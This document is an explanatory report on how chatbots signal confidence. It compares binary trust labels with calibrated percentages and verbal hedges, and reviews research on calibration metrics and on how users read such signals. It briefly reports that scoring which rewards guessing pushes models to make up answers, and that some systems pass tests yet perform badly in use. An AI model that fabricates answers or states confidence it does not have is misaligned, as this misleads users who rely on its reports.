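Some of the best evidence in favour of binary labels comes from an experiment about choosing between AI systems. Economists call a product with hidden faults a lemon. Buyers who cannot tell lemons from good products may become unwilling to pay what the good ones are worth. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created a market with hidden lemons for 330 people. Participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90%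 of the time and lemons 15%.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was either high or low and so worked like a binary label. All good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, because those lemons did well on tests but badly in use.

| Lemons among the ten systems | High-scoring systems that were good | Average accuracy of high-scoring systems | Extra right answers per ten decisions from seeing scores |
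|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The scores helped participants choose better systems without leading them to delegate more decisions. A trust signal should produce this kind of selectivity.

But the value of a high score depended on how many lemons there were. Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. At that accuracy, participants should have handed decisions to high-scoring systems when there were three or six lemons, and decided for themselves when there were nine. A "Verified" badge has the same weakness. If a chatbot's answers get worse and the check still passes a third of the wrong ones, a larger share of badged answers will be wrong, but the badge will look the same.

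Another group of 30 participants faced nine lemons but saw a second indicator, the quality of each system's training data, which identified every lemon. They got about three more answers right per ten decisions than participants who saw only names. The richer signal helped here, where the simple score had failed. These participants still handed over only 58% of their decisions, although they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time.

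### The argument for replacement

The argument for replacing binary labels with richer signals has five premises:

1. Some of an AI system's answers are more reliable than others.
2. A binary label hides much of this variation.
3. A richer signal can track the variation.
4. People can understand the richer signal.
5. People who understand it rely on the AI more selectively, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

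Reliability clearly varies, since a chatbot's answer to the tenancy question can be right in one place or month and wrong in another.

Percentages would add little to a binary label if almost all of a chatbot's badged answers were 99.9% likely to be right and almost all of its unbadged answers were guesses. They would add much more for a chatbot with many answers that were 80% to 99% likely to be right, because different users' thresholds lie in that range.

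Whether a signal tracks reliability depends on how developers compute it, and whether people understand it depends partly on its form. Showing that binary labels have faults does not settle either question.

Even people who understand a signal may not act on it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain why their best-informed participants still made so many decisions themselves. A more detailed signal would not necessarily remove any of these.

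### In defence of yes and no

Binary labels are quick to read and can be easy to produce. A program can award a badge by comparing a notice period with a table of current rules, without estimating any probabilities. Simple labels can also work. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), every type of warning label that the researchers tested reduced trust in false information, whether the warning came from an AI or another source, but not every type reduced people's intention to share it.

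Defenders of binary labels can add that many decisions are binary. The tenant either writes to the landlord or does not. A tenant given a figure of 87% still has to work out whether that is enough, which many people will not do well.

These are good reasons to keep the display simple, but they do not justify using the same threshold for everyone. Taking an umbrella is also a yes-or-no decision, yet a percentage chance of rain is useful because some people mind getting wet more than others. Graded labels can also be quick to use. One of Fischer and colleagues' interviewees said that a label modelled on the graded energy labels on washing machines "helps me to land on a decision immediately".

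Quick verdicts can also mislead readers. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) cites a study in which people tended to adopt an AI's credibility labels for online posts even when the AI was wrong and their own judgement had been right. The paper's own browser tool highlights weak arguments and suggests searches, but leaves the verdict to the reader. Some people who tried it found that it did not suit their aims or way of thinking, so avoiding verdicts has a drawback too.

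### Trust as not asking

A deeper objection to graded signals comes from the philosophy of trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that one form of trust consists in no longer asking whether something will do its job. A climber halfway up a wall relies on the rope whether or not they are worried about it, but they trust it only once they have stopped worrying and can concentrate on the climb. In another of Nguyen's examples, spouses share a shopping list, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it without wondering whether the other made a mistake.

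On this account, trust is a disposition to accept something and to resist questioning it. People need such trust because they have too little attention to check everything they depend on. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) goes further and argues that the most basic kind of trust comes before people can form justified beliefs.

If Nguyen is right, trusting a chatbot lets people stop asking whether to rely on each answer, and a percentage beside every answer could defeat that purpose. A tenant who had to compare 83% with 91% all afternoon would keep facing that question, like a climber who inspected the rope before every move.

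Nguyen's own account contains several replies. The unquestioning attitude comes in degrees, usually covers only particular functions and gives way to strong enough evidence. Nguyen can doubt a friend's claim about the cast of one film and still trust the friend about films in general. Similarly, a tenant could accept a chatbot's answers about England without question and still respond to a warning about Scotland. People can also ask questions before they trust, as climbers do when they test their equipment. A signal that shows where a chatbot is reliable could help users decide where they can stop asking.

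Nguyen also warns against gullibility, or being too quick to let outside tools and sources direct our thinking. Climbers can reasonably stop thinking about a sound rope, but not about one that fails in one fall out of twenty. For the tenant about to move out, unquestioning trust in answers that are 95% likely to be right costs five times as much on average as checking them.

The objection is strongest against signals that users have to read every time. A chatbot could estimate the reliability of every answer and show a warning only when the estimate fell below the user's own threshold. If the estimate were 96%, the tenant about to move out would see a warning and the curious tenant would not. This would keep the simplicity of a binary label without applying the same threshold to everyone, but the chatbot would need to know what was at stake for each user. Users would also tend to read no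 warning as approval, so the chatbot would have to mark any answer whose reliability it could not estimate.

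## What a graded confidence signal asserts

Most alarms are binary, and designers usually set them to go off at slight signs of trouble so that they miss few real emergencies. This causes many false alarms, so people start to ignore the alarms. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a graded alternative, the likelihood alarm display, which tells operators how likely it is that something is wrong. Participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a problem, with help from a simulated monitoring system. The results indicated that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

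*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes an experiment in which 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers, 30% of which were faulty. After each alert, they had to decide whether to repair the container based only on the alert. Repairing a good container carried the same penalty as ignoring a faulty one. All three versions of the system showed a green light for containers that seemed fine and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, but they divided the alerts differently.

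| System | Alert | How often the alert was right | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two kinds | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three kinds | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made the most wrong decisions with one kind of alert and the fewest with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed, which Wiczorek and colleagues consider the more serious error, did not differ significantly.

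An ideal operator would have gained nothing from the amber level, because amber alerts were right half the time and acting on them was on average no better than ignoring them. The level helped the students because it separated out the weakest alerts, which they almost always ignored. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have treated red and amber as "act" and the rest as "ignore", in which case a binary alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well. In a follow-up experiment with 60 students, both that binary alarm and the system with three kinds of alert helped people tell faulty containers from good ones, and the binary alarm led to the fewest misses.

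Other results are mixed too. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people given likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms but are more likely to respond to the true ones, especially when they are busy. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no overall benefit from giving student pilots a middle level of warning for aircraft that might come too close. In their first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when flying was easy and slowed them when it was hard.

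### What "80%" means

The answer "two months" is either right or wrong, so "Confidence: 80%" cannot mean that it is 80% right. It is a claim about a group, namely that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. In symbols, a signal is calibrated if, for every level p that it uses,

P(right | confidence = p) = p

Researchers often measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

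ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ n) × |average confidence − share right|

Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure, known as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

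The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One confidence signal shows 80% for every answer. A second shows 95% for 80 of the answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are right. A third splits the answers into the same two groups but shows 99% for the first and 95% for the second.

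| | 80% every time | 95% or 20% | 99% or 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Cost to the curious tenant | $100 | $60 | $200 |

With the first signal, each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.64, for an average of 0.16. With the second, the 76 right answers marked 95% add only 0.0025 each, and the average over all 100 answers is 0.07.

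The first two signals are both calibrated, but only the second helps anyone choose which answers to check. The last row applies the signals to the curious tenant, who loses $1 by checking an answer and $10 by relying on a wrong one. This tenant should therefore check any answer that is less than 90% likely to be right. With the first signal, the tenant checks all 100 answers. With the second, the tenant checks 20 and accepts 80, including 4 wrong ones. The third ranks the answers just as well as the second, but a tenant who treated its numbers as probabilities would check nothing and accept all 20 errors.

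*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses an example like the first signal to argue that researchers have paid too much attention to calibration and too little to discrimination. A signal can also be calibrated on average but have large errors within groups, for example if overconfidence about Scotland and underconfidence about England cancel out.

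A chatbot can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating its confidence. If an answer has probability q of being right and the chatbot reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A weakness of ECE is that the result depends on where researchers draw the bands.

### Getting confidence out of a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and the other three letters a combined 0.2, its confidence in A is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared several ways of measuring confidence on 23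 small and medium-sized models and found that this method was the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Token probability works less well as a confidence signal for ordinary prose. The usual approach is to average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, but these depend on wording as well as content. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the notice period is two months but is equally likely to write "two months' notice" and "notice of two months". Each wording then has a probability of only 45%, although the model is still 90% sure of the claim. Wording can also raise the average, because "months" is a likely word after "at least two" whether or not the claim is true. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, average token probability had a calibration error of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for the models' hedges. Many companies also hide the token probabilities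 of their best models from outsiders.

A second method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If seven replies out of ten give two months, the confidence is 70%. For prose, a program must first group replies that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording do not count as disagreement. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that a measure of this kind was the most robust signal it tested, but ten replies take roughly ten times as much computation as one. Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. A chatbot that learned mostly from pages written before May 2026 might give the old notice period ten times out of ten.

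Asking the chatbot for a percentage is simpler and requires no access to its internals. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the percentage is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it. Percentages were the worst-calibrated signal in Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. The models favoured multiples of five and sometimes expressed confidence below 25%, although a blind guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

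One variant asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true" as the confidence signal. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. On three sets of factual questions, the method's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

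Finally, developers can train a separate estimator. They collect questions with known answers, record the model's internal activity as it answers them, and train a small program to predict from that activity whether an answer is right or how much repeated answers would vary. Once trained, the estimator needs little compute to run. But it learns patterns from its training questions, and Yona and colleagues report that estimators of truthfulness often generalise poorly to new kinds of question. For example, an estimator trained on tenancy questions from 2025 would have learned to treat "two months" as a sign that an answer is right.

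Developers can also correct a signal afterwards. If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time, the chatbot can show 70% instead. This improves calibration for similar questions, but it cannot improve discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order.

### How well calibrated current models are

The best models can give useful confidence percentages on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of books, and facts the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

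Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their true chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation.

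Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so reporting 83% on every question would have given it a score of about 0.14. Its actual score was lower, which means that it also reported higher percentages, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. But some of that difference was easy to achieve, because a quarter of the questions were unknowable by design and a model could report 25% on those.

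Calibration can be far worse on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to choose open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average estimate of its chance of solving each problem was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%.

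The estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved three of the eight problems that it put at 80–89%, but only two of the 42 that it put at 50–59%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 the model would have scored by reporting 10% for every problem. A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

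The study probably made the model look more overconfident than it would on ordinary questions. The model had to predict success before it started, which is harder than judging a finished answer. It also picked the problems using its own estimates, and selecting this way tends to favour problems whose estimates are too high.

### Hedges as grades

A verbal hedge such as "probably" is a graded signal too. To test hedges for calibration, researchers have to turn them into numbers. Tao and colleagues asked people to rate the confidence that different sentences expressed, then trained a small program to imitate the ratings. They acknowledge that an average rating hides a lot of disagreement, since a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%.

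Another approach is to give the model a fixed scale. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt that assigns percentages to 17 phrases, such as 92% to "almost certain", 51% to "about even" and 21% to "unlikely". "Probable", "probably" and "likely" are all between 68% and 71%, so the scale has fewer than 17 useful levels.

Tao and colleagues tested how well hedges separated right answers from wrong ones on short factual questions. The table gives the AUROC for two of their models.

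| Model | Hedges, ordinary prompt | Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

GPT-5's hedges were almost useless and its percentages fairly good, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt asked for hedges. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the contrast is a good reason for developers to test the particular signal that users will see, because a model's "probably" may be uninformative even if its percentages are informative.

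These tests compare hedges with the facts. Researchers can also check whether hedges match the model's internal confidence, which they usually estimate from how consistently it repeats an answer. Yona and colleagues call this match faithful uncertainty. A chatbot that gives "two months" every time and states it firmly is faithful even if the law has changed. Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is easier to achieve than knowing which answers are true, because it depends only on the model. They also argue that current models are poor at it.

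Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, set an easier test. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people, but readers could still learn what it meant if the model always used it the same way. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence with a hedge, they measured the model's internal confidence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence for each hedge.

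Within one set of questions, the average confidence for each hedge was fairly stable. For GPT-5, the averages learned from some questions differed from its confidence on others in the set by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set, the error rose to 0.26. The averages for different hedges were also close together.

Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like these, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge, so the signal is closer to binary than graded. Larger models showed several distinct levels of confidence,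 but the levels were close together.

How confident a hedge sounds also varies between languages. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to judge how confident a chatbot's phrases sounded. Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to phrases meant to express high confidence, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings to those meant to express very low confidence. A company that translated its English hedges word for word could change how confident its chatbot sounded.

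### What developers ask of an unsure model

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The 2025 version includes the rule "Express uncertainty", according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule is a guideline, a default that can give way to what the user wants.

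In the honesty section of Anthropic's document *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to be calibrated as well as truthful and transparent, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. But they also want Claude to avoid being helpful in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". To meet both demands, a model has to hedge selectively, which requires discrimination as well as calibration.

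Such documents describe developers' aims, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs. In 2025, OpenAI had a rule about expressing uncertainty, yet Tao and colleagues found that year that GPT-5's hedges did no better than chance under an ordinary prompt.

### Declining to answer

"I don't know" is the lowest grade a chatbot can give. It means that confidence fell below some cut-off, but not how far below. Researchers score it in different ways. Tao and colleagues count it as zero confidence when measuring discrimination and leave it out when measuring calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace it with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving it out would make models that decline the hardest questions look better than they are.

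Models sometimes refuse for reasons other than uncertainty. When models in *ConfidenceBench* declined to identify a word in a book, the reason was usually copyright. A tenant told "I can't help with that" by a chatbot needs to know whether the refusal reflects uncertainty about the law or a rule against giving legal advice.

Declining to answer also loses some right answers. If the chatbot with the 95% and 20% signal declined to give the 20 answers marked 20%, it would avoid 16 errors and lose 4 right answers, and 5% of its remaining answers would be wrong. Real signals usually separate right answers from wrong ones less cleanly. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model that is wrong 25% of the time, cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers when the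 AUROC was 0.71, and about 28% when it was 0.85.

The chatbot in the example loses only 5% of its right answers, although its AUROC of 0.875 is not much higher. This is partly because it starts with fewer errors, but signals with very different patterns of confidence can also have the same AUROC. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend showing how many right answers a model would lose at each error rate. They also propose that models hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them. If answers are 60% likely to be right, hedging keeps the six in ten that are correct, but it is safe only if users take the hedge seriously.

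Common tests of AI models discourage both hedging and declining. Many give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that OpenAI thinks this scoring encourages models to make things up and suggests that tests penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). A penalty of 3 points sets the cut-off at 75%. The curious tenant's 90% threshold would require a penalty of 9 points, and the 99% threshold of the tenant about to move out would require 99. A test with one fixed penalty can't match both, just as a badge with one fixed threshold can't.

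## How people interpret confidence and source indicators

A calibrated percentage helps a tenant only if the tenant reads it as the chance that the answer is right, and many people read it differently. People also disagree widely about what words such as "likely" mean, and they judge an answer partly by its length, subject and tone.

### Four readings of "85% confident"

In 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues ran interviews, a survey and a large experiment in the United States (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). In the interviews, they showed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects. One reply had a high confidence rating, such as 85%, and another had a low one, such as 30%.

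All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had at least four ideas of what confidence meant. Several switched between these ideas during the interview.

| What "85% confident" means to the reader | What the tenant would conclude about "two months" |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | It could be wrong, so checking may be worthwhile |
| 85% of the answer is right | Some part of it is wrong |
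| The answer closely matches its source | It is as good as the source, which may be out of date |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | There is no need to check again |

Only the top-row reading fits a calibrated percentage. The bottom-row reading is the most dangerous because people take the percentage as a reason not to check the answer, when it means that 15% of such answers are wrong. One interviewee said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

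Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had arrived at them. Eight young people are too few to establish how common each view is, but their responses show that percentages need explaining.

Interviewees treated sources as proof. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", although that person had followed chatbots' links to websites that did not exist. Another said they skipped the sources when in a rush. Some thought one credible source was enough, while others wanted as many as ten.

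Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. When asked whether they checked its answers, 947 said they sometimes did, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. Their most common methods were looking for more information online, reading the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said about the topic. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health and 77% when it was unsure about the law, compared with 42% for games and role-play.

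The most common reason people gave for checking was to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%), followed by wanting to be sure before passing them on (52.2%). Only 38.9% mentioned high stakes. These results are self-reported, and "some of the time" could describe both a person who checks most answers and one who checks a few a year.

### An experiment with 5,151 people

For the experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each participant a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another stated a dose five times the usual starting dose.

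Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

Initial trust was highest with plain labels and lowest with percentages, even though the interviewees liked percentages. The gap was small, and the type of indicator explained only about 0.3% of the variation in initial trust.

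The 0.3% figure understates the indicators' effect because it compares, for example, everyone who saw a percentage with everyone who saw no indicator. If seeing 85% raised trust and seeing 30% lowered it, the two effects would largely cancel out. Comparing high with low confidence is more informative. The table gives average ratings of the answer's accuracy from participants who saw some indication of confidence.

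| Comparison | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence | 3.77 | 3.62 |
| Right or wrong answer | 3.77 | 3.62 |
| Physics or medical question | 3.75 | 3.60 |

These differences are all about 0.15 points. A confidence label therefore affected people's ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, mainly because correctness had so little effect. On average, people rated the wrong answers well above the middle of the scale.

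Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence levels without regard to correctness, so "high confidence" appeared on wrong answers as well as right ones. This isolated the label's effect on opinion, but because the labels contained no information, the experiment could not show whether an informative label would help. If every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, and the two effects had simply added up, the gap between right and wrong answers would have roughly doubled to about 0.3 points, which is still small on a five-point scale.

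Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust, and correctness explained nearly half of the variation. This is little evidence against indicators, because people who already know the right answer don't need a hint about it.

Trust fell by 1.42 points on average after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. It also fell further overall when the chatbot had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But trust probably fell further in part because it started higher, and a chatbot that understates its confidence will lead people to check answers that are right.

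The experiment measured people's opinions of a screenshot. Participants could not click on a source, ask a second question or lose anything by believing a wrong answer, so the results do not show whether indicators change how people rely on a chatbot. Participants who saw source icons with a confident or cautious sentence gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer, even though they had not read any of the sources. Their ratings were significantly higher than those of participants who saw the confidence bubble.

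### How likely is "very likely"?

If a chatbot says "probably two months" instead of giving a percentage, the tenant has to guess how probable that is. Some of the best evidence on such guesses comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives fixed meanings to seven phrases.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Participants gave a best estimate and the lowest and highest values that seemed possible. The table shows how many gave a range entirely within the official range.

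| Phrase | Official meaning | No guide to the phrases | Guide one click away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, because a reader who took "likely" to mean 60% to 90% would fail it. Most of the ranges did partly fit. But readers' best estimates were also poor, because they varied greatly from person to person and were too close to 50%.

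Budescu's team later repeated the study in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) writes that people in every sample read the phrases as less extreme than the IPCC authors intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

A chatbot that used the IPCC's scale would therefore cause unnecessary checking. The curious tenant should rely on any answer that is more than 90% likely to be right, but would read "very likely" as 70% and look the answer up.

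*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the 17-language study, printing the numbers beside the probability words raised average agreement with the official scale from 27% to 40%. The comparison group could follow a link to a table of meanings, but opened it only about one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people and the scale that American intelligence agencies use. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with numbers in brackets. Neither a linked table nor a note that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the phrase helped much. In a pilot, only 4 of the 12 people who could have used the note noticed it.

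The overlap score is a little unfair to precise readers. If the official range is 5% to 20%, someone who answers 10% to 15% scores only 33%, although their whole answer falls within that range. Even so, it is fairly clear that chatbots should include the number in the answer itself, as in "very likely (over 90%)", because few people will look for the meaning on a help page.

In these experiments, however, readers judged what the authors meant, and a reader can understand that a chatbot means 90% without believing it. Wintle and colleagues mention readers' existing beliefs, including their politics, as one reason agreement stayed low in the climate study even when the numbers were shown. Another reason is that the IPCC's categories overlap. Few people would guess that "likely" officially covers everything above 66%, including 99%.

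Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. Researchers used American responses to work out new cut-offs for four phrases, then tested them on British and Australian responses. Agreement was around 40%, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own definitions. This improvement required no learning and was about as large as the one from printing numbers.

No fixed definition of a word like "possible" will suit every sentence, though, because readers interpret it differently depending on the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%. People gave the same phrase a higher probability when the event it described was common or had severe consequences. A tenant might therefore assign a higher probability to "you could possibly lose your home" than to "you could possibly lose part of your deposit", even if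 the chatbot was equally unsure about both.

### When the chatbot's dictionary differs from the reader's

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and mostly gave similar numbers, though theirs tended to be higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a model wrote "possible" to mean an even chance, the average reader would think the event less likely than that.

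A model may also interpret a word in isolation differently from how it uses the word when answering questions. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 expressions from earlier research and used these values to score the hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight tests, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, which used GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance, so a reader would have done better to ignore the hedges than to take them at face value.

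Duan and colleagues propose scoring each hedging word by how often the model's answers that use it are right. If a model's answers with "possible" are usually right, the word gets a high score for that model. A developer could use a table of these scores to replace the model's "possible" with whichever word people would read correctly. One table might not work for every set of questions, since Liu and Cohan found that a hedge's meaning can shift from one set to another.

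### Longer answers seem more reliable

Without any indicator, people look for signs of confidence in the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people across the main experiments read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

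The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. There was also a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates were further from the models' real accuracy than the models' own confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people overestimated the models.

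The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to easier questions would expect higher accuracy. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but its cause remains because users still can't see the model's internal confidence.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answers, and "I am sure" raised it. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was. People were most confident with the long explanations and least confident with the third version, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was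 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

A chatbot that attaches reasons or conditions to its answers could make them more convincing without making them easier to judge. For example, three paragraphs on the Housing Act could have this effect on an answer of "two months".

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by analysing only the responses in which the two already matched, such as low-confidence answers that included "I am not sure". Both gaps narrowed, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. They also could not look anything up or decline to answer, as people outside the study often can.

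### Friendly openings and habitual confidence

The same hedge can also have different effects in different contexts. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game. Participants saw a trivia question and the opening of a chatbot's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the chatbot, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing.

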